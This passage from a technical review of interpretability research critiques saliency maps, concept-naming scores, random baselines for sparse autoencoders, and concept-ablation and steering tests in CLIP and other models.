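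In one test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four photos into one picture and named one to four of the objects in the text. The score is the share of the total pair strength that has the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own photo and negative between a word and the other three.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maps, gradients (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
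| Separate maps, Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise gradients (Moeller and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, most parts left visible | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Separate maps almost inevitably score low. When the text names four objects, a good image map highlights all four photos, and the map is the same for every word. Only a quarter of the highlighted area belongs to any given word, so the score is 0.25, the same as chance. The test confirms that separate maps cannot represent pairings between words and photos, but it provides little evidence about how well they represent anything else.

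Pairwise gradients did best on images with several objects, but FIxLIP was better at finding which sets of patches and words raise or lower CLIP's similarity score. Baniecki and colleagues attribute FIxLIP's advantage to the single-part and within-modality terms that the gradient method omits. The comparison somewhat favours FIxLIP, because both its fitting procedure and the test use masked inputs.

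Pairwise maps can show errors that separate maps would not. In one FIxLIP example, the strongest link was between "doll" in the caption and a patch of the photo showing the word "dollar". An image map would have highlighted only the patch. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses pairwise gradients to predict where people look.

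These maps explain CLIP's similarity score, so a strong link generally means that a patch and a word match, which is relevant to shared concepts. To study a joint concept such as irony, researchers would need pairwise maps of a feature inside a fused model. Masking could produce them, but more slowly, because a fused model would need a million full runs to test every combination of 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts. CLIP can encode each masked image and text once and then compare the encodings.

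### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing gradients back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without a trained model.

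In the integrated gradients map, a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized. The map's positive and negative values had been scrambled almost as soon as randomization began, but this was not apparent from looking at the map.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned how much the test proves, because most of its photos had one object in the centre. A random network may also respond mainly to that object, in which case similar maps would not mean the method is faulty. They trained a network on pairs of photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photo determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one.

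Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two more problems with the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise gets one of the best possible scores, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so anything the lower layers ignore should stay unhighlighted in the map even after the test. Guided backpropagation failed the test but beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

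Critics of the test agree that a map which ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they argue that the test is a poor way to rank methods. It can still expose a fault. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one new method's maps from before and after the last three layers were randomized had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with each other. The paper attributes this to exploding values in the calculation, which hide the effect of any change in those layers.

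The randomisation test needs adapting for concept maps. A map for a feature in layer 6 uses only the first six layers, so randomising later layers cannot change it, and randomising earlier ones destroys the feature. Comparing maps for different features on the same photo might be more useful. If "smile" and "hat" have the same map, it probably reflects the photo rather than either feature.

### Features that describe other parts of the image

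An accurate map of where a feature is active can still mislead, because the features at one position may describe another part of the image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues call this problem metonymy, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another connected with it (*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, 2026).

Researchers divided photos of birds and faces into parts and trained simple classifiers to predict attributes, such as bill shape, from the features of a single part. They obtained these features in two ways. Late masking runs the whole photo through the model and then averages the features inside the part. Early masking blocks the exchange of information between parts in every layer, so the features of the head, for example, contain no information from the wing.

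Part specificity is the accuracy of the right part minus the average accuracy of the other parts, where accuracy is mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |

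(DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image encoders trained without text.)

With late masking, CLIP's features from the wrong part of a face were almost as informative about an attribute as those from the right part. Early masking is an important control because some attributes are correlated. For example, a bird's head colour often predicts its wing colour, which probably explains why the bird scores stay low even when no information can leak.

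A model that attends to the mouth may therefore be picking up information about the eyes, and a map that highlights the mouth would not show this. The problem affects any map that lays features from a late layer over the photo. Moeller and colleagues usually compute their pair scores for the second-to-last layer, and acknowledge that features there no longer belong strictly to one position. Maps that trace a feature back to the pixels avoid this particular problem.

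The experiment shows what a classifier can extract from a part's features, but not what a given model actually uses. A second result suggests that models benefit from the leakage. When Aniraj and colleagues trained a model whose predictions could use only isolated parts, its accuracy on face attributes was 63.5%, compared with 72.0% for an ordinary model. Accuracy on birds fell by only half a point. Adding the restricted model's predictions to those of its unrestricted first stage raised accuracy on faces to 73.9%, but the combined prediction again depends on features that mix information from the whole face.

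### Concepts supplied by a segmentation model

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, tried to make maps that identify *what* a classifier detects as well as where. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.
2. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, looks for each attribute in photos of that class. The method drops attributes that it rarely finds or that cover too little of the object.
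3. For each remaining concept, the method averages the classifier's features over 100 outlined segments and subtracts the average for 100 segments of other concepts. The difference is the concept's direction.
4. In a new photo, the method finds where the classifier's features point in that direction, and multiplies this by a standard map of what matters to the predicted class.
5. It blanks out each concept's region, measures how far the probability of the class falls, and uses the result to weight the concept's map in a combined map.

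The combined maps did slightly better than the best competing method. On ImageNet photos with the ResNet50 classifier, their insertion score was 59.11 against 58.03 (higher is better) and their deletion score was 8.49 against 9.53 (lower is better). On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, the ConEx scores matched the actual effect of removing a part somewhat more closely than the other methods' scores.

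These tests change the input and measure the classifier's response, so they provide evidence about the classifier, but mostly about which parts of the image matter to it. The deletion test also resembles step 5, which already weights each concept by the effect of blanking it out. The concepts account for only part of the result. When Elisha and colleagues replaced their directions with ones made by four older methods, the insertion score fell from 59.21 to between 56.98 and 58.16. That is still well above the 54.92 scored by Grad-CAM, a common saliency method that doesn't use concepts.

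Most of the evidence on whether the concepts are named correctly relies on the segmentation model, GroundedSAM. One test measures how well a concept's direction matches the features of new segments of that concept. ConEx scored 0.68 on ResNet50, and the next-best method scored 0.56. But GroundedSAM outlined the new segments as well as the original ones. If it outlined the whole head whenever the prompt was "yellow beak", the direction would represent heads and still match the new segments well.

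"Smile" and "white teeth" would be especially hard to separate because GroundedSAM would probably outline the mouth for both prompts in many of the same photos. The two directions would then be nearly identical, and their different names would come from the prompts rather than from anything in the classifier.

In a study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time, compared with 58% and 34% for two older methods. This supports the claim that the concepts look coherent, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses what their names describe.

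Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that ConEx depends on GroundedSAM. ConEx also does not produce maps for individual photos with vision transformers, the type of image encoder in most of the multimodal models discussed here. It does compute concept directions for vision transformers, by running the whole photo through the model and averaging the features inside the segment. This is late masking, so a direction named after the beak may contain a good deal of information about the rest of the bird. This leakage may be weaker in the middle layer that ConEx uses.

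### Changing what the map highlights

A saliency map is most useful as a hypothesis about location. If the map for a feature highlights the mouth, researchers know what to change next, and replacing the content is more informative than blanking it out. Three edits to a portrait would separate the two names:

| Edit | If the feature means "smile" | If it means "white teeth" |
|---|---|---|
| Close the mouth but keep the smile | stays high | falls |
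| Show bared teeth without a smile, as at the dentist | falls | stays high |
| Keep the smile but turn the teeth yellow | stays high | falls |

If the feature's activation stays high after all three, neither name is right. The feature may respond to mouths in general or to something elsewhere in the face.

Moeller and colleagues ran a simple version of this check by replacing the word for one object in a correct caption with a plausible wrong one. They compared the pair score between the word and the object's box in the photo before and after the change. The score fell in about 95% of cases in a small hand-made set, but in only 74% of cases in a larger set of automatically generated captions. CLIP's overall similarity fell in 89% of the generated cases, so in at least 15% of them the similarity fell but the map did not show the expected drop at the object.

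## Human ratings, automated scores and random baselines

A name based on a feature's strongest examples and their saliency maps can seem right but be wrong for inputs nobody checked, so researchers have developed ways to score names. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless feature would score. In two recent studies, features that depended heavily on random numbers often scored nearly as well as ordinary ones.

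### How a name gets a score

Automated scoring usually has two steps. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version for features of a language model:

1. Collect up to 15 of the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what they have in common.
2. Give the description to a separate GPT-4o-mini along with 100 test texts. Half of them activate the feature, at varying strengths, and half are random texts that do not. The model predicts which texts activate the feature, and the score is the share it gets right.

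Guessing gives 0.5. People can do both steps too, and photos can take the place of texts.

The second step matters because the strongest examples can be unrepresentative. For example, a feature might activate on 1,000 of 100,000 photos. If the ten photos that activate it most strongly all show dogs, anyone who sees only those will name it "dog". But only 300 of the 1,000 show dogs, and the others show brown sofas, carpets and autumn leaves. Another 4,700 dog photos in the collection do not activate the feature.

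If the test draws its 50 activating photos from the whole range, about 15 will show dogs. The name "dog" will correctly classify those 15 and about 48 of the 50 other photos, for a score of 0.63. If the 50 activating photos all come from the very top of the range and all show dogs, the same feature and name score 0.98.

The choice of inputs that do not activate the feature matters just as much. Suppose a feature detects ironic posts about the weather, and someone describes it as "posts about the weather". The test uses 50 activating posts and 50 random ones. If 2% of random posts are about the weather, the description correctly classifies all 50 activating posts and 49 of the random ones, so it scores 0.99. It would do badly only if the test included many sincere posts about the weather. A test with random negatives therefore mostly checks whether the description has the right topic, which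 is often clear from the photo or the caption alone.

Other scores do without names. Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to only one thing. One way to measure this is to ask a separate image encoder how similar each pair of images is, then average the similarities, giving more weight to pairs that activate the feature strongly:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the feature's activation on image *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of images *i* and *j*, and the sums run over all pairs. Two dog photos with activations of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 give a score of 0.9. Adding a sofa photo with an activation of 0.5, whose similarity to each dog photo is 0.2, lowers the score to (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55.

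A score like this depends on which images the separate encoder represents as similar. A photo of a storm captioned "lovely weather" and one of a burnt dinner captioned "delicious" are both ironic but look nothing alike, so a feature that responds to irony would probably score badly.

### What people saw and what they said

The MULTIVIZ study by Liang and colleagues also had an intermediate condition, which helps to explain why people agreed more on names when they saw more. Each condition had five people:

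| What people saw | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One example with highlights | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| The same, plus other strong examples without highlights | 0.60 | 3.67 |
| The same, with highlights on all examples | 0.69 | 4.50 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra examples. With so few people, the final increase from 0.60 to 0.69 could easily be due to chance, yet confidence rose by almost a full point.

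Highlights can raise agreement by showing people the part that matters, or by steering everyone towards the same answer. Liang and colleagues remarked that different highlights would lead to a different name, but did not test this. Researchers could test it by giving a second group the same examples with highlights taken from a different feature. If that group agreed just as strongly on another name, agreement would be a poor measure of accuracy. Both groups could then predict which new inputs activate the original feature, and only the genuine highlights should improve their predictions.

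In another MULTIVIZ experiment, which did have correct answers, people used only the visualisations to predict how LXMERT would answer a question. They were right 55.0% of the time when they saw how much each part of the image and the question mattered, and 81.7% when they saw everything MULTIVIZ offers. The experiment had only three people per condition and 20 questions, but it is better evidence of understanding than agreement on a feature's name, although it concerns the model's answers rather than any single feature.

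The names also led to a discovery that others could check. Liang and colleagues looked at the five features most active when LXMERT made mistakes, and people recognised two of them as being about colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the cases in which "blue" was the correct or the predicted answer, because a bug in widely used software swapped the red and blue channels of every image. The names were right that the problem involved colour, but the analysis placed the fault at the prediction stage, when the bug was in the preparation of the images, before the model had processed anything.

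Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, ran a much larger study. CFM is a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts, trained on the features of image patches from CLIP. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated a concept most, with the active regions marked, and rated how consistent they were on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 1,000 questions, each rated by five workers, 908 showed real concepts and 92 were controls, whose five images came from randomly chosen concepts.

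Raters judged more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were 3 or higher. Rarely active concepts scored slightly higher than common ones, probably because common ones tend to be more general and cover more varied images.

Wittenmayer and colleagues dropped every rater who had given a control more than 3. This removed all control ratings above 3, so the controls are useless as a baseline. The exclusion does not obviously inflate the main result, since removing lenient raters should lower the scores of real concepts too.

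The bigger limitation is that the controls don't include the top five images for a random direction in CLIP, which might look quite consistent to raters. The controls instead use five images from unrelated concepts, which will nearly always look like a jumble, so they only test whether a rater is paying attention. Raters also judged only each feature's top five images, so a feature like the hypothetical dog feature would have passed.

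Wittenmayer and colleagues also measured how mixed the concepts were, using an entropy score on which lower means purer. CFM's concepts were modestly purer than CLIP's own neurons, scoring 0.869 against 0.926. CFM's score fell to 0.814 when they masked out everything except the active region, but they did not score the neurons that way, so the 0.814 can't be compared with the neurons' 0.926.

### Comparing concepts with human judgements of similarity

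Researchers can test a whole set of concepts at once by checking whether images or videos with similar concepts also seem similar to people. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, a method that describes each image or video by weighting every entry in a fixed list of words and phrases. Two videos count as similar if their weights are similar. Peirone and colleagues compared these similarities with human judgements of how alike pairs of videos were in their main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions.

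The average rank correlation with people was 0.563. It was 0.517 for Perception Encoder, the model GRACE was built on, and 0.509 for an earlier concept method, SpLiCE. But the result depends on the list:

| List of words and phrases | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| 2,139 entries | 0.563 |
| 700 entries | 0.510 |
| 414 entries proposed by GPT-5.4 | 0.523 |

Changing the list can cost more than GRACE gained over the plain encoder, and with 700 entries it did slightly worse than the encoder.

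The comparison with the encoder is also uneven, because the two used different measures of similarity. When Peirone and colleagues rebuilt each video's vector from its weights and scored it the way they had scored the encoder, the correlation was only 0.415. A useful further test would be to describe each video by the encoder's raw similarity to the same 2,139 entries, without GRACE's training.

The test cannot check whether concepts are named correctly. If someone swapped the labels "kitchen" and "bicycle" throughout, the distance between any two videos' weights would stay the same, and so would the correlation. This matters less for GRACE, whose entries are words from the start, than for concepts named afterwards. But GRACE's weights can still look odd. The strongest entry for rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g" was active for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. These associations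 are plausible, but they would mislead a reader who took the entries as a description of the picture.

### Language models as judges

Many papers from 2026 replace some or all of the human raters with a model. Wittenmayer and colleagues used both human raters and a model. CFM names a concept by finding the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the concept's direction. The name can be badly wrong. One concept for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, until they added the direction of a more general potato concept to it. To check the names on a larger scale, they had GPT-5-mini judge whether each of the ten most active concepts was present in photos.

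CFM's names scored 42.8 percentage points higher than names drawn at random from its own list. For two earlier methods, the same comparison gave margins of 26.2 and 20.4 points. Subtracting a random baseline was a good decision, because names from a list full of words like "indoors" would often be right by luck. The judge was asked only whether anything in the image looked like the concept, which is a lenient test, but the random names were judged the same way.

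A second judge, GPT-5.5, checked CFM's claims that one concept is a special case or a part of another. Of the 1,000 pairs it received, it found at least one concept inconsistent in 273 and no clear parent and child in another 351. It confirmed the proposed relation in 300 of the remaining 376, which is the 79.8% accuracy the paper reports, but only 30% of all 1,000 pairs. Human raters found most pairs mostly or fully related, but their question was easier because two concepts can be related without either being a part or a kind of the other.

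Judges also differ in how generous they are. Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PriCBMs*, asked three models to rate concepts for recognising private information in photos, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Judge | LaBo (earlier method) | PriCBMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.89 | 3.61 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 3.64 | 4.03 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 2.61 | 3.50 |

All three judges rated PriCBMs higher than the alternative, which is reassuring. But Gemini rated the alternative higher than the other two judges rated PriCBMs, so a score means little unless the same judge rated both methods. The comparison covered only 12 images, with three concepts for each, and used no human judges.

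Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, had a model rate how relevant concepts were to passages of text. Human raters who checked small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale, so it is not clear that models are too generous overall. Madsen and colleagues still argue that no such rating can show that people would recognise a concept. A model can write a fluent label for texts that have nothing in common, and a person can accept the label as reasonable without having thought of it themselves. The researchers therefore ran a separate human study. Their work covers only text, but the problem is at least as serious for images, where the naming model and the judging model may make the same mistakes.

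### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Even a perfect judge would leave open whether a high score means that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. The encoder computes the features' activations, and the decoder holds their directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted kinds on the same data:

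- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which process only text. On the naming test, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 (0.88 in the more detailed results). The table has the other scores for one layer of Gemma. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies something like the sentiment of a review, and guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering the others.

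| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract compares baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing with the ordinary autoencoder's 0.72 on both, but the two baseline scores come from different autoencoders. No single baseline matched the ordinary autoencoder on everything. Across both models and all the layers tested, the ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. The other 19 are weak evidence of no difference, because there were only three training runs for each autoencoder.

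The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is about 29 times the typical value for two random directions.

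Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the 0.8 limit of any of the random starting points. But that limit still allows a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, which may be enough to be useful. This cannot fully explain the scores, because they fell only slightly when the limit was raised to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31. Editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

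The encoder affects a feature's name more than the decoder does, because it determines which inputs activate the feature. Both kinds of frozen decoder leave the encoder free to learn, so their features can respond to real patterns even if the directions are arbitrary. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest test of whether random features get good names. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still enough for a researcher to make random features look convincing by publishing only the best 20.

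### Good reconstruction without the right features

Nobody knows the correct features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be the case in language models. They set each autoencoder to use the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

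Four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK recovered three despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

This result is strong evidence against treating explained variance as a sign that an autoencoder has found the right features, but it is weaker evidence of how often autoencoders fail on real models. Fitting 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions is demanding, and the directions were active independently, whereas concepts such as "storm" and "cloud" tend to occur together. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions came about as close to the ordinary one as those of the other designs. These doubts apply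 to CFM, which uses a Matryoshka design with BatchTopK, but a concept that raters found consistent may well be one of the common ones that such designs do recover.

### Ordinary autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse. They let the autoencoder learn normally and randomised the model it was trained on. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four variants:

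- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained table of word vectors left in place
- the trained model with its input replaced by noise, so that a word gets a new random vector every time it occurs

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then had to decide whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised ones overlapped. The noise variant scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised variants did relatively worse, which fits earlier work that found a clear difference for single-layer transformers.

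The noise variant helps explain the result. In an untrained network, the word "deadline" still starts from the same vector every time, and random layers partly preserve that consistency. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "deadline", and the description "the word 'deadline'" will predict its activations very well. The high score is correct, but it doesn't require the model to have learned anything.

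Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised models differ in how widely a feature's activation is spread over different words, which they measured as entropy. A feature that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but tended to stay low in randomised models. Entropy alone is not enough to identify a trained model, because the noise variant had the highest entropy of all. However, a feature that fires on many different words and still has an accurate description is hard to get from an untrained network.

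### What the baselines refute

The two studies rule out the common inference that if people or models can name a feature, then the model being studied learned that concept and the autoencoder found it. They do not show that models lack concepts, or that no autoencoder feature corresponds to one. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how people evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself. Some evaluations are also more reliable than others. For example, the stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues distinguished a trained GPT-2 from an untrained one.

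A random feature can be easy to name for a reason that is to the model's credit. If *r* is any direction of length 1, then for two inputs with vectors *x* and *y*,

|*r*·*x* − *r*·*y*| ≤ ‖*x* − *y*‖

Two photos whose vectors are 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1 along every direction, including random ones. If a trained model places storm photos close together and one of them happens to score very high along a random direction, the others will score high too, and the direction's top examples will make it look like a storm feature. The model has learned to group storm photos, but the direction is not special.

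A test that identifies shared concepts by comparing the images and texts that activate a direction could also count a random direction as shared. Once the modality gap is removed, CLIP's vectors for a photo and its caption should be fairly similar, so a random direction will tend to give the two similar scores. Reports of shared concepts would be easier to judge if they included the number of random directions that pass the same test.

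Korznikov and colleagues ran a small control on CLIP's image encoder, comparing trained autoencoders from four layers with ones that had random weights. They looked at images from four levels of activation instead of only the strongest. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Nobody rated the images, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of the difference, but this kind of display would expose the imaginary dog feature. Adding 100 questions about random directions to a study like CFM's, with the same five images and the same raters, would cost about $50 in rater payments, at ten cents per answer and five answers per question.

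A researcher looking for a joint concept such as irony might test 8,000 features of a fused model on the four pairings of storm and beach photos with "lovely" and "awful" captions, then report the feature with the largest interaction between image and caption. If interactions are spread throughout the model, many random directions will have some interaction too, and the best of 8,000 may have a large one by luck. The reported feature should therefore have a larger interaction than the best of 8,000 random directions, after all are rescaled to the same variance, and should do so again on posts not used in the search.

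## Testing whether a concept drives the model's output

A feature could respond to irony more strongly than the best of 8,000 random directions and still have no effect on the model's answers. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a concept. If *h* is an internal vector and *v* is the concept's direction, with length 1, the usual formula is

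*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The dot product measures how much of *v* the vector *h* contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. For *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so *h*′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *h*′ and *v* is zero, and the part of *h* at right angles to *v* stays the same.

Removing a concept entirely may produce an abnormal vector, for example if ordinary inputs all contain between 4 and 6 units of *v*. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore subtracts ((*h* − *μ*)·*v*)*v* from *h*, where *μ* is the average vector, so that every input ends up with the average amount of the concept.

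With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can subtract only the feature's own contribution, which is its activation times *v*. This may leave some of *v* in the vector. If the activation in the example is 1.5, 0.5 units of *v* remain, which came from other features whose directions overlap with *v*.

Steering adds a direction *d* to an internal vector *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. The direction is often the difference between two average vectors. Khayatan and colleagues used steering to turn "yes" answers into "no". Swapping exchanges the amounts of two concepts in one vector. A related method, activation patching, copies internal vectors from the model's run on one input into its run on another.

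Ablation tests whether the model relies on the concept for the given inputs, while steering only tests whether changing the concept's strength changes the output. A swap test is harder to pass by accident because the edit has to produce a particular new answer, which general damage to the vector is unlikely to do.

### Removing and exchanging concepts in CLIP

*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) removes and exchanges concepts in CLIP's image vectors. The method begins with canonical correlation analysis, which finds one direction for images and one for texts whose amounts correlate as strongly as possible across matched pairs. It then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the storm-and-dog example with a modality gap, the modality number is the same for every photo, so it cannot correlate with anything. The storm number is 0.8 or 0 in both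 photos and captions, so the analysis would pick up the topic and not the gap.

The rest of the method names the concepts and edits them:

1. Convert the image directions into 500 concept vectors, the columns of a matrix *C*.
2. Average CLIP's image vectors for each of 500 ImageNet classes. Pair each concept with one class so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, and give the concept that class's name, such as "beagle".
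3. For a new image vector *x*, find the weights *w* that minimise ½‖*Cw* − *x*‖² + *λ*Σ|*w*ᵢ|. The second term pushes weights towards zero.
4. Set a concept's weight to zero to remove it, or transfer the weight to another concept. Then rebuild the vector.

The code is only moderately sparse. Accuracy was highest when about half of the weights were zero, which leaves roughly 250 concepts active for each image.

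To score the edits, Gordon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ImageNet image vectors. They measured how far the probability of a class fell when they removed its concept, and how far the probability of a different class rose when they transferred the weight to that class's concept:

| Method | Fall after removal | Rise after transfer | Similarity of rebuilt vector to original |
|---|---|---|---|
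| SCoCCA | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| TCAV | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Varimax | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| k-means | 0.47 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| SpLiCE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| NMF | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

(TCAV learns each direction from labelled examples, Varimax rotates the directions found by PCA, and SpLiCE uses the CLIP vectors of common words and phrases.)

According to the paper's text, SCoCCA outperformed every alternative on these measures, but TCAV did better on removal, both here and with a smaller CLIP model (0.79 against 0.77). TCAV's lead may not mean much, because its rebuilt vectors were poor copies of the originals. The fall is measured from the original vector rather than from the rebuilt vector before the edit, so any class information lost in rebuilding counts as an effect of the removal.

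The transfer result is more impressive, because a bad copy would not usually look like one particular other class. But it is unclear how the paper calculated the scores. Before an edit, the probabilities of the other 74 or so classes in this test add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.014. They cannot fall by the average of 0.09 that the k-means score implies. SCoCCA's 0.95 may therefore not be exactly a rise in probability either.

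SCoCCA's concepts are not discoveries in the sense used in the earlier sections. SCoCCA named each concept after the class whose average vector it most resembled, then evaluated it with a classifier for the same classes. The captions probably contained the labels too, with every beagle photo paired with the text "An image of a beagle", for example. If so, canonical correlation analysis amounts to looking for directions that separate the labelled classes.

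The test also relies on a classifier that Gordon and colleagues trained themselves, rather than on CLIP's own output. Removing concept *i*, with vector *c*ᵢ, changes the classifier's logit for a class by −*w*ᵢ(*β*·*c*ᵢ), where *β* holds the classifier's weights for that class. The test therefore measures how well the concept's direction lines up with those weights. A more direct test of CLIP would check whether the edited photo becomes less similar to the text "An image of a beagle". Making the same edit to text vectors would then test whether the concept works in both modalities. The comparison also doesn't include random directions.

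### Four posts and one contrast

CLIP's encoders cannot contain a joint concept, so a test for irony needs a fused model. Suppose researchers have found a candidate irony feature in one. They show the model a post, ask whether it is sarcastic, and record the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". *PragMatch* uses the same score. They do this for four posts, with both cues, only the image cue (the storm), only the text cue (the praise), or neither, and calculate

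*f*(both) − *f*(image) − *f*(text) + *f*(neither)

This is the contrast from the section on language models, now applied to the model's output instead of a feature. EMAP removes the same kind of interaction from a whole dataset. All the logits below are invented:

| Photo and caption | Unedited | Irony feature removed | Random direction removed | "Yes" direction removed | Storm feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
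| Storm, "lovely weather" (both) | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Storm, "awful weather" (image) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Beach, "lovely weather" (text) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Beach, "awful weather" (neither) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contrast | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Without any edit, the contrast is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8. An additive model with the same scores for the other three posts would score the ironic post at 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.2, so the remaining 1.8 of the actual 3.0 comes from combining image and text. Removing the irony feature reduces the contrast to 0.3, while removing a random direction reduces it to 1.7.

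The "yes" direction makes the model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything. Removing it lowers the ironic post's score by one point, but it also lowers the other three scores by one point, so the contrast stays at 1.8. Testing only the ironic post would make the removal look like a success.

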